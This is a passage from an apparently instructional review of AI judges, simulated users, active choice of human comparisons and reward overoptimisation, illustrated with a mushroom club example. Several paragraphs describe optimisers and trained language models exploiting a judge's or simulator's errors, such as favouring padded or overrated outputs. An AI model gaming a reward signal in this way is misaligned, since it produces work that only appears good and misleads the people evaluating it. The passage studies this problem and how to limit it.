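4. **Report.** The user receives the criteria, their weights and their correlations with the judgements.

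The regression method, partial least squares, suits data with many overlapping measures and few judgements. Ordinary regression could give two nearly identical measures huge weights with opposite signs. In the version of partial least squares used here, each weight is proportional to the covariance between the standardised measure and the judgements. If clarity has a correlation of 0.6 with the members' ratings, warnings about lookalikes 0.3 and length 0.1, their weights are in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1.

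Ryan and colleagues tested the result on five kinds of human feedback, using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With one of the two language models they tried, AutoMetrics had the highest τ on all five tasks. The paper reports that the largest gain over a plain AI judge was 33.4%, for product descriptions that people had marked with a thumbs up or down. Its results table gives 0.382 against 0.272, a 40% gain, though with wide margins of error. Other gains were small. For simplified sentences, τ rose from 0.294 to 0.316, which without ties would mean putting about 66% of pairs in the right order instead of 65%.

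On the three datasets where the researchers varied the number of judgements, performance levelled off at about 80. With fewer judgements, results differed a lot from run to run. On travel plans, with 37 training examples and the other language model, AutoMetrics had a τ of −0.034, which is no better than random and below the plain AI judge's 0.199.

The researchers also used AutoMetrics to guide an optimiser in improving the instructions for an AI agent that helps simulated airline customers. The agent attempted 25 training tasks eight times each, AutoMetrics fitted three criteria to the 200 results, and the optimiser rewrote the instructions to raise the score on those criteria. On 25 new tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 60% to 72%. Optimising for actual success on the training tasks gave 68%, a difference of only one task. The labels here were also automatic records of success,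 so the experiment shows that fitted criteria can guide a search but doesn't test criteria fitted to human opinions.

Ryan and colleagues warn that the regression can pick up spurious criteria that match the judged examples by chance. In the airline experiment, the automatic filter removed two criteria with negative weights, and the researchers expected criteria based on only 25 tasks to partly describe those tasks rather than good service. The risk grows with the number of criteria tested. If the club tests 30 worthless criteria that are independent of each other, the chance that at least one passes a 5% significance test is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. The software prints a warning when a correlation is not significant, but a person who knows the subject still needs to read the list. A forager would notice that "mentions autumn" has a high weight only because the members happened to judge the best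 explanations in October.

### Simulated users

An AI model can also stand in for a person doing a task. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, used this approach to choose which kinds of explanation to study with people. They trained a machine-learning model, the simulated user, on the information a participant would see, along with the correct answers, and then tested it on new cases. A computer produced the correct answers, so this screening needed no human judgements.

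The researchers compared several common kinds of explanation. LIME and SHAP both score how much each input feature contributed to a single prediction, but calculate the scores differently. Anchors gives a rule that is enough to determine the prediction. A GAM is a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, so people can inspect the effects directly. The table shows accuracy with each when the simulated user was given the most data.

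| Task | Explanation | Simulated user | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a model's output | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| | Anchors | 94% | 76% |
| | none | 89% | 71% |
| Say whether raising a feature raises the output | LIME | 100% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | GAM | 64% | 46% |
| | none | 60% | 49% |
| Detect faulty training data | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64% |
| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
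| | none | 67% | 41% |

The results for people in the first task come from an earlier study by other researchers. For the other two, Chen and colleagues recruited 20 crowd workers for each kind of explanation. Simulated users and people agreed on the large differences between explanations. Both did clearly best with LIME in the second task and with SHAP and GAM in the third. Their levels of performance did not match at all, and neither did the small differences between explanations. For example, in the second task the simulated user did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse.

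People shown SHAP scores were right less often than chance. Some may have wrongly read a positive score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output. A simulated user that learns from correct answers can learn to ignore a misleading score, so its results don't show that the score will mislead people.

This method also doesn't measure whether people can use the information. A simulated user able to follow a tree's branches would score 100% whether the tree had nine nodes or 400, because either tree contains everything needed to predict its own answers. The club could use the method to discard explanations that lack the necessary information, but not to choose the most readable of those that remain.

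### Duels between prompts

In an open-ended search, an AI judge can compare the candidates directly. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) searches for prompts, the instructions given to a language model. In each duel, two prompts are used to answer the same question, and an AI judge picks the better answer. A query rule chooses which prompts to compare next. The method selects the prompt that beats the most other prompts, where beating a prompt means winning more than half of the duels against it.

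On a set of reasoning tasks, the search began with 20 prompts and ran for 30 rounds of 25 duels. Twice, the program replaced the 10 weakest prompts with rewritten versions of the three strongest. The search did not use correct answers, and its winning prompt was more accurate than those of the other label-free methods on 13 of 16 tasks.

The most informative result came from a task on geometric shapes, where the method did badly. The prompt that the AI judge ranked first had an accuracy of 59.8%. When the researchers used correct answers to choose from the same collection of prompts, they found one with an accuracy of 71.2%, so the search had produced a good prompt that the AI judge ranked too low. On most of the other tasks, choosing with correct answers added less than four percentage points. A team could therefore use its labels for the final choice, which would help most where the AI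 judge is weakest.

A better AI judge also helps. When two prompts gave different answers, Llama 3.3, the model used for the main results, picked the correct one 59%, 89% and 85% of the time across three tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so 87%, 98% and 99% of the time. When both prompts gave the same answer, the AI judge compared their reasoning instead. Those judgements were less reliable, and giving them less weight often led to a good prompt sooner.

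In a second set of tasks, which involved answering search queries, Llama 3.3 both guided the automated search and scored the results. To check the scores, 10 volunteers compared 20 pairs of answers without knowing which method had produced them. On average, 87% of the volunteers agreed with the AI judge. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose only pairs to which the AI judge had given different scores. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their search optimises quality as measured by the AI judge and may therefore favour the style that the judge scores highly.

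### What AI judges favour

Bias from presentation order is easy to detect, because swapping two candidates cannot change which one is better. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four AI judges compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, the swap reversed between 24% and 53% of their verdicts, depending on the model and the layout. The judges mostly favoured whichever summary was placed next to the article. Disagreement between the two orders fell by 44% to 65% when the judges could answer "Equal" and were told to reflect on each criterion before deciding.

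If a program randomises the order, these errors mostly cancel out over many comparisons. A preference for length does not cancel out, so the optimiser can easily raise the score by making outputs longer. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons. When the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won 57%. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, since a longer summary can include more of the article.

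It is therefore better to measure how much more an AI judge favours longer responses than people do. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini favoured them 11.3 points more than people did, while the small model Qwen2.5-7B favoured them 1.9 points less. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested AI judges that can also read images by making responses wordier without changing their meaning. The extra words influenced the verdicts even more than order did.

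AI judges may also favour their own output, which matters whenever one model both writes the candidates and judges them. *MM-JudgeBias* found that models tended to score their own responses higher, but Zarei and colleagues found no such tendency overall in the one model they could test. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that a model's own answers may really be better, so a difference in scores alone does not show favouritism. Researchers can separate favouritism from quality on tasks with checkable answers, but not as easily on a question like which mushroom explanation is clearer.

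Using a panel of AI judges reduces the errors that differ between judges, but not those they share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared AI and human ratings of how verbose various models were. The AI ratings correlated at 0.87 with response length, and the human ratings at only 0.44. People evidently meant more by "verbose" than a high word count, and adding more AI judges would not have revealed this.

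### What a few human labels can correct

Some disagreements come from instructions that are too vague. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) tested automatically written programs that grade how relevant a document is to a search topic. Without examples, the programs gave grades that were too high. Sixteen human labels per topic removed most of this bias and raised agreement with human assessors by 0.10 to 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect. More than half of the gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade, probably because they showed how the assessors separated one grade from the next. The choice of documents to label mattered more than the number. The club could likewise start with one explanation that its members consider excellent, one good, one poor and one useless.

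Giving an AI judge examples does not always help. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), adding 20 labelled examples to the judge's instructions raised its agreement with people from 0.80 to 0.86, but the test had only 10 items. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) found that a single scored example did not reliably improve accuracy. Nearly all the improvement came from stating the criteria and averaging several scores from the same judge.

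Labels can also calibrate an AI judge, which means converting its scores to the scale that people use. If the judge gives 8 to explanations that members rate 6 on average, the program replaces 8 with 6. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found it more efficient to calibrate a whole panel of AI judges together than to keep only the best five. On one benchmark, the best five needed more than 300 labels to match the accuracy that the full panel reached with 75.

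Calibration corrects averages much better than individual scores. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), it reduced the average error against workers' ratings to 0.003 or less, but the calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Calibration also cannot improve a ranking if it always converts higher scores to higher or equal ones, because the top candidate stays first or ties for first. If an AI judge gives padded explanations higher scores than others, they will still rank above or tie with the others after the club corrects the judge's scale. Calibrated scores are more useful for estimating an average, as in prediction-powered estimates, which combine many AI scores with a few human ones.

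### Agreement on ordinary candidates can mislead

An AI judge can agree well with people in general and still be poor at picking a winner. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four chatbot responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The correlation between its scores and stored reference scores was 0.47, which many teams would find acceptable. He then measured how much of the possible improvement the AI judge achieved:

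recovery = (quality of its choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best choice − quality of a random choice)

If random choices average 50 points and the best ones 70, an AI judge whose choices average 60 has a recovery of 50%. GPT-5's recovery was 21%. It picked the best response 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts, and within prompts it was only 0.27. In the club's case, an AI judge and the members might agree that explanations for common mushrooms are good and those for rare ones bad, but disagree about which of four explanations for the same mushroom is best. Only agreement about explanations for the same mushroom helps in choosing one. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of the comparisons between responses to the same prompt were ties.

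Including obviously bad candidates in the test hides the AI judge's difficulty in separating good ones. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, the correlation rose to 0.82 and the recovery to 67%, although GPT-5 was no better at separating the good responses. A club that checks its AI judge on a mixture of sensible explanations and gibberish would overestimate the judge in the same way.

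Comparing responses directly recovered some of the lost information. With two responses to choose from, GPT-5's recovery rose from 21% to 61%. But in a stricter test with four responses and a fixed budget, direct comparison did worse than scoring. Recovery also varied by AI judge, from 19% for Llama 3.3 to 69% for GPT-5.2 on a shared sample of 500 prompts. The reference scores are only a stand-in for human opinion, so these figures may not carry over to a club's members.

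A random check can also miss the overrated candidates that a search brings to the top. Suppose the club has 500 explanations, and the AI judge scores 490 of them just as the members would. It gives its highest scores to the other 10, which are long and full of Latin names, and which the members hate. If the members check 50 explanations at random, the sample will contain one of those 10 on average, and there is a 35% chance that it contains none, so agreement will look nearly perfect. But the optimiser ranks those 10 at the top, so the club always ends up with one of them.

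The same thing can happen without any rewriting or training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), picking an AI judge's favourite of 16 computer programs created a gap between judged and actual correctness, with judges from several model families. The judges overrated or underrated the programs depending on whether their instructions were lenient or strict. An optimiser that keeps generating new candidates can widen such a gap into overoptimisation.

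Members should therefore judge some of the explanations that the AI judge ranks highest, and compare several explanations for the same mushroom. In a small trial with 24 prompts, Landesberg used four responses from a single model. These responses resemble each other, as candidates late in a search often do. The overall correlation was 0.70, higher than in the main experiment, but recovery was only 2%.

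## Choosing which candidates to show people next

Members of the mushroom club can judge only a few more trees, so the club has to decide which ones to show them. Their judgements can help the club learn what members like, which makes the predictor more accurate across the whole collection, and can also help it find the best tree. At the start, almost any judgement helps with both, but later a judgement may help with only one. For example, asking whether a poor tree deserves 20 points or 30 improves the predictor but cannot change which tree is best.

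A club needs its predictor to be accurate over a wide range if it will reuse it, for example to steer a program that builds new trees, but only near the top if it will pick one tree and stop. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues, 2025) compared several query rules on mathematical test functions with simulated judges. On a function called Levy13, a more exploratory rule produced a better predictor than another rule but a worse final choice. Its predictor put 82% of random pairs in the right order, against 77% for the other rule's, but its final choice fell short of the best possible score by 0.029 on average, against 0.016.

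### Four query rules

Each rule scores every possible question and selects the highest-scoring one to ask. The first two rules below score single candidates, and the other two score pairs.

| Rule | Value of the question | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest uncertainty | deviation | the candidate the predictor knows least about |
| Upper confidence bound | prediction + κ × deviation | the candidate that could plausibly be the best |
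| Expected utility of the best option | E[max(s_A, s_B)] | the pair whose better member should score highest |
| Knowledge gradient | P(A wins) × best prediction if A wins + P(B wins) × best prediction if B wins − best prediction now | the pair whose answer should most improve the final choice |

The deviation is the standard deviation of the prediction, κ is a weight the club chooses, s_A and s_B are the hidden scores, and E is the average over the scores that are possible under the predictor. Virgolin and colleagues used the first rule in 2021. Lage and colleagues used the second in 2018, but reversed it because shorter times are better.

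In the earlier Gaussian process example, members had rated one tree at 70. An unjudged tree close to it had a prediction of 64.1 with a deviation of 6.1, and a distant tree had a prediction of 50.2 with a deviation of 10.0. Greatest uncertainty picks the distant tree. Under an upper confidence bound with κ = 1, the near tree wins by 70.2 to 60.2. With κ = 4, the distant tree wins by 90.2 to 88.5. The switch comes at:

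κ = (64.1 − 50.2) / (10.0 − 6.1) ≈ 3.6

If the collection also contains a tree at distance 1, with a prediction of 59.7 and a deviation of 8.4, that tree beats both for any κ between about 2 and 6. In a varied collection, the rule therefore tends to move outwards in steps.

Thompson sampling uses random draws instead of the fixed weight. The program draws a score for each tree from that tree's predicted distribution and shows people the tree with the highest score. If the near and distant trees were the only candidates, it would pick the distant one about 12% of the time.

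The rules for choosing pairs come from preferential Bayesian optimisation, which fits a Gaussian process to comparisons and uses it to choose the next one. Suppose the club shows the tree it has already rated, which has a predicted score of 66.0, beside one of the two unjudged trees. The near tree has a 35% chance of being better than the rated tree, and the distant tree has a 7% chance. The expected score of the better tree in the pair is 67.1 with the near tree and 66.4 with the distant one. Under the rule called expected utility of the best option, which compares pairs by this expected score, the near tree is the better choice.

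The knowledge gradient is calculated from what the club would do after each possible answer. Assume that each member's impression of a tree contains noise with a standard deviation of 5. Members then have a 41% chance of preferring the near tree to the rated one. If they do, the near tree's prediction rises to 66.3, the rated tree's falls to 65.7, and the club changes its choice. Asking about the near tree is therefore worth 0.41 × 0.6, or about 0.25 points. Members have an 11% chance of preferring the distant tree to the rated one. That answer would raise the distant tree's prediction from 50.2 to 63.2, but the rated tree would still be ahead at 63.4. With only these trees to choose from, asking about the distant tree is worth nothing, because neither answer would change the club's choice.

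Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, derived an exact formula for these updated predictions, which researchers had previously approximated. They also explain that if people never made mistakes, the pair with the highest expected utility of the best option would also have the highest knowledge gradient. But the expected-utility rule tends to pick two candidates so close to the predicted best that a real judge can barely tell them apart. The knowledge gradient allows for noisy answers and places the two candidates on either side of the predicted best.

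Wu and Gardner tested the rules with simulated judges on six mathematical functions with two to seven dimensions. When the judges made few errors, the knowledge gradient beat random choice and the other rules on all but one function, getting closer to the optimum after 100 chosen comparisons. It did nearly as well against the others when the judges made many errors. In a separate test with error-free answers, expected utility of the best option did slightly better, because the knowledge gradient was allowing for errors that didn't occur.

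### When a prediction of 50% is worth a question

When a comparison has a predicted probability of 50%, its answer is the hardest to predict, but asking is useful only if the 50% comes from a lack of data. If the pair is truly tied, the club learns nothing from the answer. Disagreement within an ensemble of predictors can reveal a lack of data. For example, if half of the predictors give tree A a 90% chance and half give it 10%, the average is 50%, and the club's answer would help show which half is right.

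If members choose A, the combined weight of the predictors that favoured A rises from 50% to 90% by Bayes' rule, and the predicted chance that A wins the next comparison rises from 50% to 82%. If every predictor had given A a 50% chance, neither the weights nor the prediction would have changed.

A query rule can pick the pair whose predicted probability varies most across an ensemble of predictors, instead of the pair whose prediction is closest to 50%. The variance is 0.16 when half the predictors give 90% and half give 10%, and 0 when they all give 50%. This works only if the predictors disagree where they lack data, and the predictors in Gleave and Irving's language-model ensembles often didn't.

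When judges may answer "equal", the rule can also account for likely ties. Erarslan and colleagues model a judge who reports a tie whenever the perceived gap is below a threshold, which the program learns from the answers. Their rule picks the candidate whose comparison should reveal most about the highest achievable score. This avoids pairs so close that a tie is likely and pairs so different that the answer is obvious. With simulated judges who couldn't separate 10% to 34% of random pairs, the method finished closest to the optimum on average on all seven test functions. When the judges never reported ties, choosing by expected utility of the best option worked better.

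The search did better when the selection rule also avoided likely ties than when only the predictor accounted for them. On one function, the rule that avoided likely ties fell short of the optimum by 0.020, while two upper-confidence-bound rules that used the same tie-aware predictor fell short by 0.039 and 0.047.

### Matching 200,000 choices with fewer than 20,000

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested the variance rule at Google DeepMind on a much larger problem. They trained a language model with 9 billion parameters to give responses that people prefer. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 responses, which form 120 pairs. An ensemble of 100 small networks, attached to one shared language model, predicted which response in each pair would be preferred, and the program selected the pair with the highest variance for judgement. Each network included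 a part whose random settings stayed fixed during training, which helps to keep the networks' predictions different from one another where data are scarce. The ensemble added less than 5% to the predictor's size.

The researchers compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Source of the responses | Updates | Pair shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | the original model | once, after all the choices | random |
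| Periodic | the latest retrained model | from scratch every 25,600 choices | random |
| Online | the current model | after every 64 choices | random |
| Information-directed | the current model | after every 64 choices | highest variance |

Asghari and colleagues measured how often the trained model's response beat the original model's on 1,000 new prompts. The information-directed algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the result the offline algorithm reached with 200,000, a gain of more than tenfold. That figure combines the effects of asking better questions and of updating the model throughout, which the online algorithm also did. The researchers conclude that each helped greatly. The online and information-directed algorithms both needed a small positive number added to every training signal, because earlier versions improved for a while and then collapsed.

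One of their examples shows what the variance rule selects. The prompt asked whether a comment about getting water from vegetables was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", where people's choice would show which answer they think is right.

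A simulator, rather than people, made all the choices in the experiment. It was a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. For each pair, it used the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate a probability, then drew a choice at random according to that probability. The same simulator scored the final models, so the experiment shows that the algorithm can learn the simulator's preferences quickly. If the language model had learned to exploit a mistake in the simulator, the evaluation would have counted this as an improvement. The simulator's choices also didn't vary with fatigue or changing standards, as people's can.

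The paper's most striking figure, a 1,000-fold gain, is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted a curve to each algorithm's results and extended both. On the extended curves, the information-directed algorithm does as well with one million choices as the offline one does with one billion. One billion is 5,000 times the 200,000 choices available for training in the experiment, so a small error in a curve's shape could greatly change the projected gain.

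### Which pairs make good training data?

Some projects skip the predictor and train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, most often with direct preference optimisation. People's answers then serve a third aim, because they are also the model's training data.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared rules for choosing which responses to have judged. Thirty language models answered each prompt, an ensemble estimated the quality of every response, and a rule chose two responses to compare. A large language model supplied the labels by scoring each of the two from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The response with the higher average was preferred.

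The researchers proposed two rules for choosing pairs of responses with a wide gap in quality. Double reverse Thompson sampling draws a random score for each response and pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response could plausibly beat the other by the widest margin. The table shows how much the resulting data improved a language model's average benchmark score and, in a separate test, a reward model's score.

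| How the pair was chosen | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling, which seeks two good responses | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| A large model's response against a small one's, with no labels | +0.137 | +0.100 |

With the two new rules, 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs produced better language models than 60,000 random pairs did. Reward models needed more, about 40,000 pairs, to match the full dataset. The rules reduced only the labelling, since all 30 models still had to answer every prompt.

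Choosing the pairs with the greatest uncertainty produced a worse language model than choosing at random, although a similar rule did well at Google DeepMind. The two projects used the answers differently, which may explain the conflicting results. Asghari and colleagues used them to train a reward model, then trained the language model partly on other pairs, each made up of the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. Melikidze and colleagues trained the language model on the labelled pairs themselves, and a model learns little from two responses of similar quality. The last row of the table supports this explanation. Assuming that the large model's response was better gave a slightly better language model than any query rule, but a poor reward model.

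Another way to get useful pairs is to change what the language model writes. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) add a bonus to the training objective for responses that differ from the ones they are paired with in ways that past comparisons have rarely covered. The model then writes more of these responses, so people can be asked to judge them.

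### Searching for prompts with human choices

People can also guide a search for prompts by comparing the answers the prompts produce. Lin and colleagues studied prompt search with human feedback in 2024. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents it as one application of a general method for choosing comparisons.

Applied to a chatbot that explains mushroom identifications, the method would work as follows. A neural network predicts a score for each prompt from its embedding and the mushroom in question. The program first picks a mushroom for which two prompts differ in a way that earlier comparisons have covered poorly. It then chooses the prompt with the highest predicted score for that mushroom, and as its rival the prompt with the highest value of:

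predicted score + bonus for uncertainty about the difference from the first prompt

Members read the two explanations and pick the better one, and the network learns from their choice. One prompt in every comparison is the current favourite, so the choices mainly test whether another prompt can beat it. A Thompson sampling version draws the rival's score at random instead of adding a bonus.

Verma and colleagues prove that the largest shortfall across all contexts (here, the mushrooms) shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of answers, so halving it takes about four times as many answers. The guarantee assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that the features capture what people care about. They tested the method on synthetic preferences.

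### Candidates that are expensive, fail or have many settings

The standard rules for pairs propose two new candidates at a time, which is wasteful when making a candidate takes as long as judging a pair. If making and judging each take 10 minutes, comparing two new candidates takes 30 minutes. Comparing one new candidate with the previous one takes 20 minutes, so a five-hour session allows 15 comparisons instead of 10. In Erarslan and colleagues' simulations, reusing the previous candidate worked best when making and judging took similar amounts of time. Proposing two new candidates worked better when judging took most of the time. Comparing each new candidate with several old ones worked best when making candidates took most of the time.

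Three operators of a machine that turns plant protein into a fibrous meat substitute tried the method. Each change of settings took 5 to 10 minutes to show in the product, and the operators had to judge the product while it was warm, so they could compare each sample only with the previous one. After 30 rounds, all three were satisfied with the recommended settings, and none found settings they preferred in one to four further attempts. The trial had no comparison group, so it shows that the method is practical but not that it beats an experienced operator working alone.

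Some candidates fail so badly that there is nothing to compare, such as a prompt that produces an empty answer. In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026) let the judge report such a failure with one click. The program then records the failed candidate as worse than every candidate that has worked. If 12 candidates have worked and 3 have failed, this adds 36 comparisons without further judgements, and the predictor steers the search away from candidates similar to the failed ones.

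In simulations where about half of all possible settings failed, the share of failed trials dropped from 30% to 11%, and the final result was slightly better. These figures come from comparing each new candidate with the best so far. Comparing it with the previous candidate led to more failures and worse results, so that approach makes sense mainly when older candidates can't be kept.

The researchers also tested the method with people who tuned three kinds of robot. In one task, a person tuned a controller that swings a pendulum upright. The pendulum failed to swing up in 4 of 20 trials with failure reports, 8 of 20 without them and 9 of 20 with random settings. One person and 20 trials are too few to establish the size of the effect. Chance failures can also mislead the method. One of the starting settings failed in one run and worked in another, and a chance failure would make the program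 wrongly lower its rating of similar settings too.

When candidates have dozens of settings, searching the whole space uses too many questions on regions that turn out to be poor. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) restricts the search to a region around the best candidate so far. In its most robust method, the region grows after several new candidates in a row beat the current best and shrinks after several in a row lose. Its other methods use the comparisons to estimate which direction improves the score. In simulations with 6 to 102 dimensions, the local methods helped most when there were many dimensions and the score changed sharply from place to place. Searching the whole space remained competitive when the score changed smoothly, when there were few dimensions or when the search had no good starting point.

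These searches are still long for a human judge. The 102-dimensional test, a simulated walking robot, began with 510 random trials and continued for 1,020 rounds. At 6 seconds a comparison, the rounds alone would take 1.7 hours, and most candidates take longer to judge. Describing the candidates with fewer variables, where possible, would save more questions than a better rule for choosing the questions.

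### When random questions are good enough

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active choice on four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using direct preference optimisation. The selection rule first picked the prompts whose responses varied most, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap. AI judges supplied the labels. Active choice gave no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each cycle of choosing questions and updating the model took about 20 times as long. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models already had most of the knowledge they needed and that their responses varied enough for random pairs to be informative.

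Active choice did help the model most likely to collapse. When Gemma-2B was trained to avoid harmful responses, random pairs lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 10 to 12 points with two of the AI judges, because some runs collapsed. With active choice, the average barely changed. The study tested only one active rule and no model above 7 billion parameters, so it does not contradict the gains at Google DeepMind, which used a different rule and training method.

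Active choice also helps little while the predictor's uncertainty estimates are unreliable. In Nadizar and colleagues' simulations of formula search, uncertainty-based questions beat random ones only after 200 to 400 answers. If the club can collect only 100 answers, it could begin with 30 on varied trees and then use an upper confidence bound, which considers the predicted score as well as the uncertainty. Active choice helps most when the candidates are well described, most of them are clearly poor, and each answer costs far more than the calculation.

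### Why chosen answers give the wrong accuracy

The answers the club has collected along the way can give a biased estimate of its predictor's accuracy, because a query rule does not pick typical questions. Suppose 80% of all pairs are easy, and the predictor is right on 90% of the easy pairs and 60% of the hard ones. Its true accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%. If an uncertainty rule makes 80% of the questions hard, the measured accuracy is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%. A rule that selects pairs with wide gaps in quality produces mostly easy questions, so the measured accuracy is too high.

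Upper confidence bounds cause a different bias, because they favour trees whose predicted ratings are too high. Members will often rate those trees lower than predicted, even if the predictor is right on average for the whole collection.

Weighting can correct such a sample if the program drew each question at random with a known probability, as Oikarinen and colleagues did with their images. It cannot help if the program always chose the top-ranked question, because most questions then had no chance of being chosen. The simplest remedy is to set aside some random questions for testing, as Asghari and colleagues did with 1,000 prompts. If the club reserves 20 of its 100 answers and the true accuracy is 84%, the standard error is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 20), or about 8 percentage points. A test of this size can reveal a useless predictor but cannot show which of two good ones is better.

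## Limiting how far the optimiser relies on predictions

An optimiser picks candidates for their predicted scores, so it favours both good candidates and overrated ones. A short search mostly finds good candidates, but a long one can end up selecting mostly overrated ones, which is called overoptimisation. How soon this happens depends partly on how far the search can move from the candidates people have judged.

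### Three ways to use a prediction

Choosing from a fixed pool carries the least risk. If the mushroom club ranks its 500 trees by predicted score, the top-ranked tree comes from the same program as the trees its members judged, and at worst the club gets a bad tree from that pool.

Evolving new candidates takes the search further from its starting point. After 50 generations, a formula has come through 50 rounds of selection on predicted scores and may not resemble any formula in the first population.

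Reinforcement learning goes furthest because it changes the program that generates the candidates. A chatbot writes responses, the predictor scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. After thousands of updates, the chatbot may routinely write responses it would almost never have written at the start.

Researchers usually measure this movement by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL. For each response the current model writes, they take the logarithm of its probability now divided by its probability under the starting model, and then average. If every response is now 10 times as probable as it was, the divergence is ln 10, or 2.3. Picking the best of n responses from an unchanged model gives:

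KL = ln n − (n − 1) / n

The divergence is 3.6 for 100 responses and 5.9 for 1,000, so it grows slowly. Reinforcement learning does not limit the growth of divergence in this way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that, without a penalty, divergence under reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

### Combining the human score with accuracy

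The club wants a tree that is accurate as well as easy to understand. Suppose it has three trees to choose from:

| Tree | Accuracy | Predicted human score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 40 | 39.6 |
| B | 96% | 60 | 57.6 |
| C | 85% | 75 | 63.8 |

An accuracy threshold of 95%, which Lage and colleagues used for their mushroom trees, rules out C and selects B. Multiplying the two scores selects C. A trade-off front, as in Virgolin and colleagues' search, keeps all three because no tree beats another on both measures. A person then makes the final choice.

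The product depends on where the scale of human scores starts. If the club adds 100 to every score, B wins. Scores fitted to comparisons have no fixed zero, so using them in a product makes little sense. A product also allows an error in the predicted score to outweigh a real loss of accuracy. If C's score is 15 points too high, its product should have been 51, and B should have won.

With a 95% accuracy threshold, the chosen tree sorts at least 95% of the mushrooms correctly, even if its predicted score is much too high. However, the threshold would exclude a tree with 94.9% accuracy that every member understands. A Pareto front has no such cut-off, but each tree on it got there partly through its predicted score, so members should judge several of them before choosing.

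### Why the winner disappoints

Even when predictions are unbiased, the highest one is too high on average. Suppose each prediction is the candidate's true quality plus an error, both independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The club picks the candidate with the highest prediction out of 100.

1. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the predictions have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41.
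2. The highest of 100 normal draws lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The top prediction is therefore about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5.
3. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance of the predictions, so on average each accounts for half of any prediction. The winner's true quality is about 1.8.

For other variances, Gao and colleagues give the general rule, which with means of zero is:

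expected true quality = prediction × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

The table shows how the disappointment grows with the size of the search.

| Candidates | Winner's predicted quality | Winner's true quality | True quality with a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

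The gap between predicted and true quality widens, but true quality still rises. Errors of this kind make a search less useful than it looks, but never harmful.

A predictor can correct for errors by shrinking its estimates, as the Gaussian process did when it gave a tree rated 70 a score of 66. If all predictions are equally uncertain, shrinking lowers the scores but doesn't change which tree ranks first. If some are more uncertain than others, shrinking can improve the choice. For example, a raw prediction of 4 with an error variance of 4 shrinks to 0.8, which puts that tree behind one whose raw prediction of 3, with an error variance of 1, shrinks to 1.5.

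Asking people to judge the candidates with the highest predicted quality helps more. If members judged the top 10 of 100 candidates without error and picked the best, its true quality would average about 2.4, almost as high as with a perfect predictor. Judging 10 random candidates would give an average of 1.5.

### When a few errors are enormous

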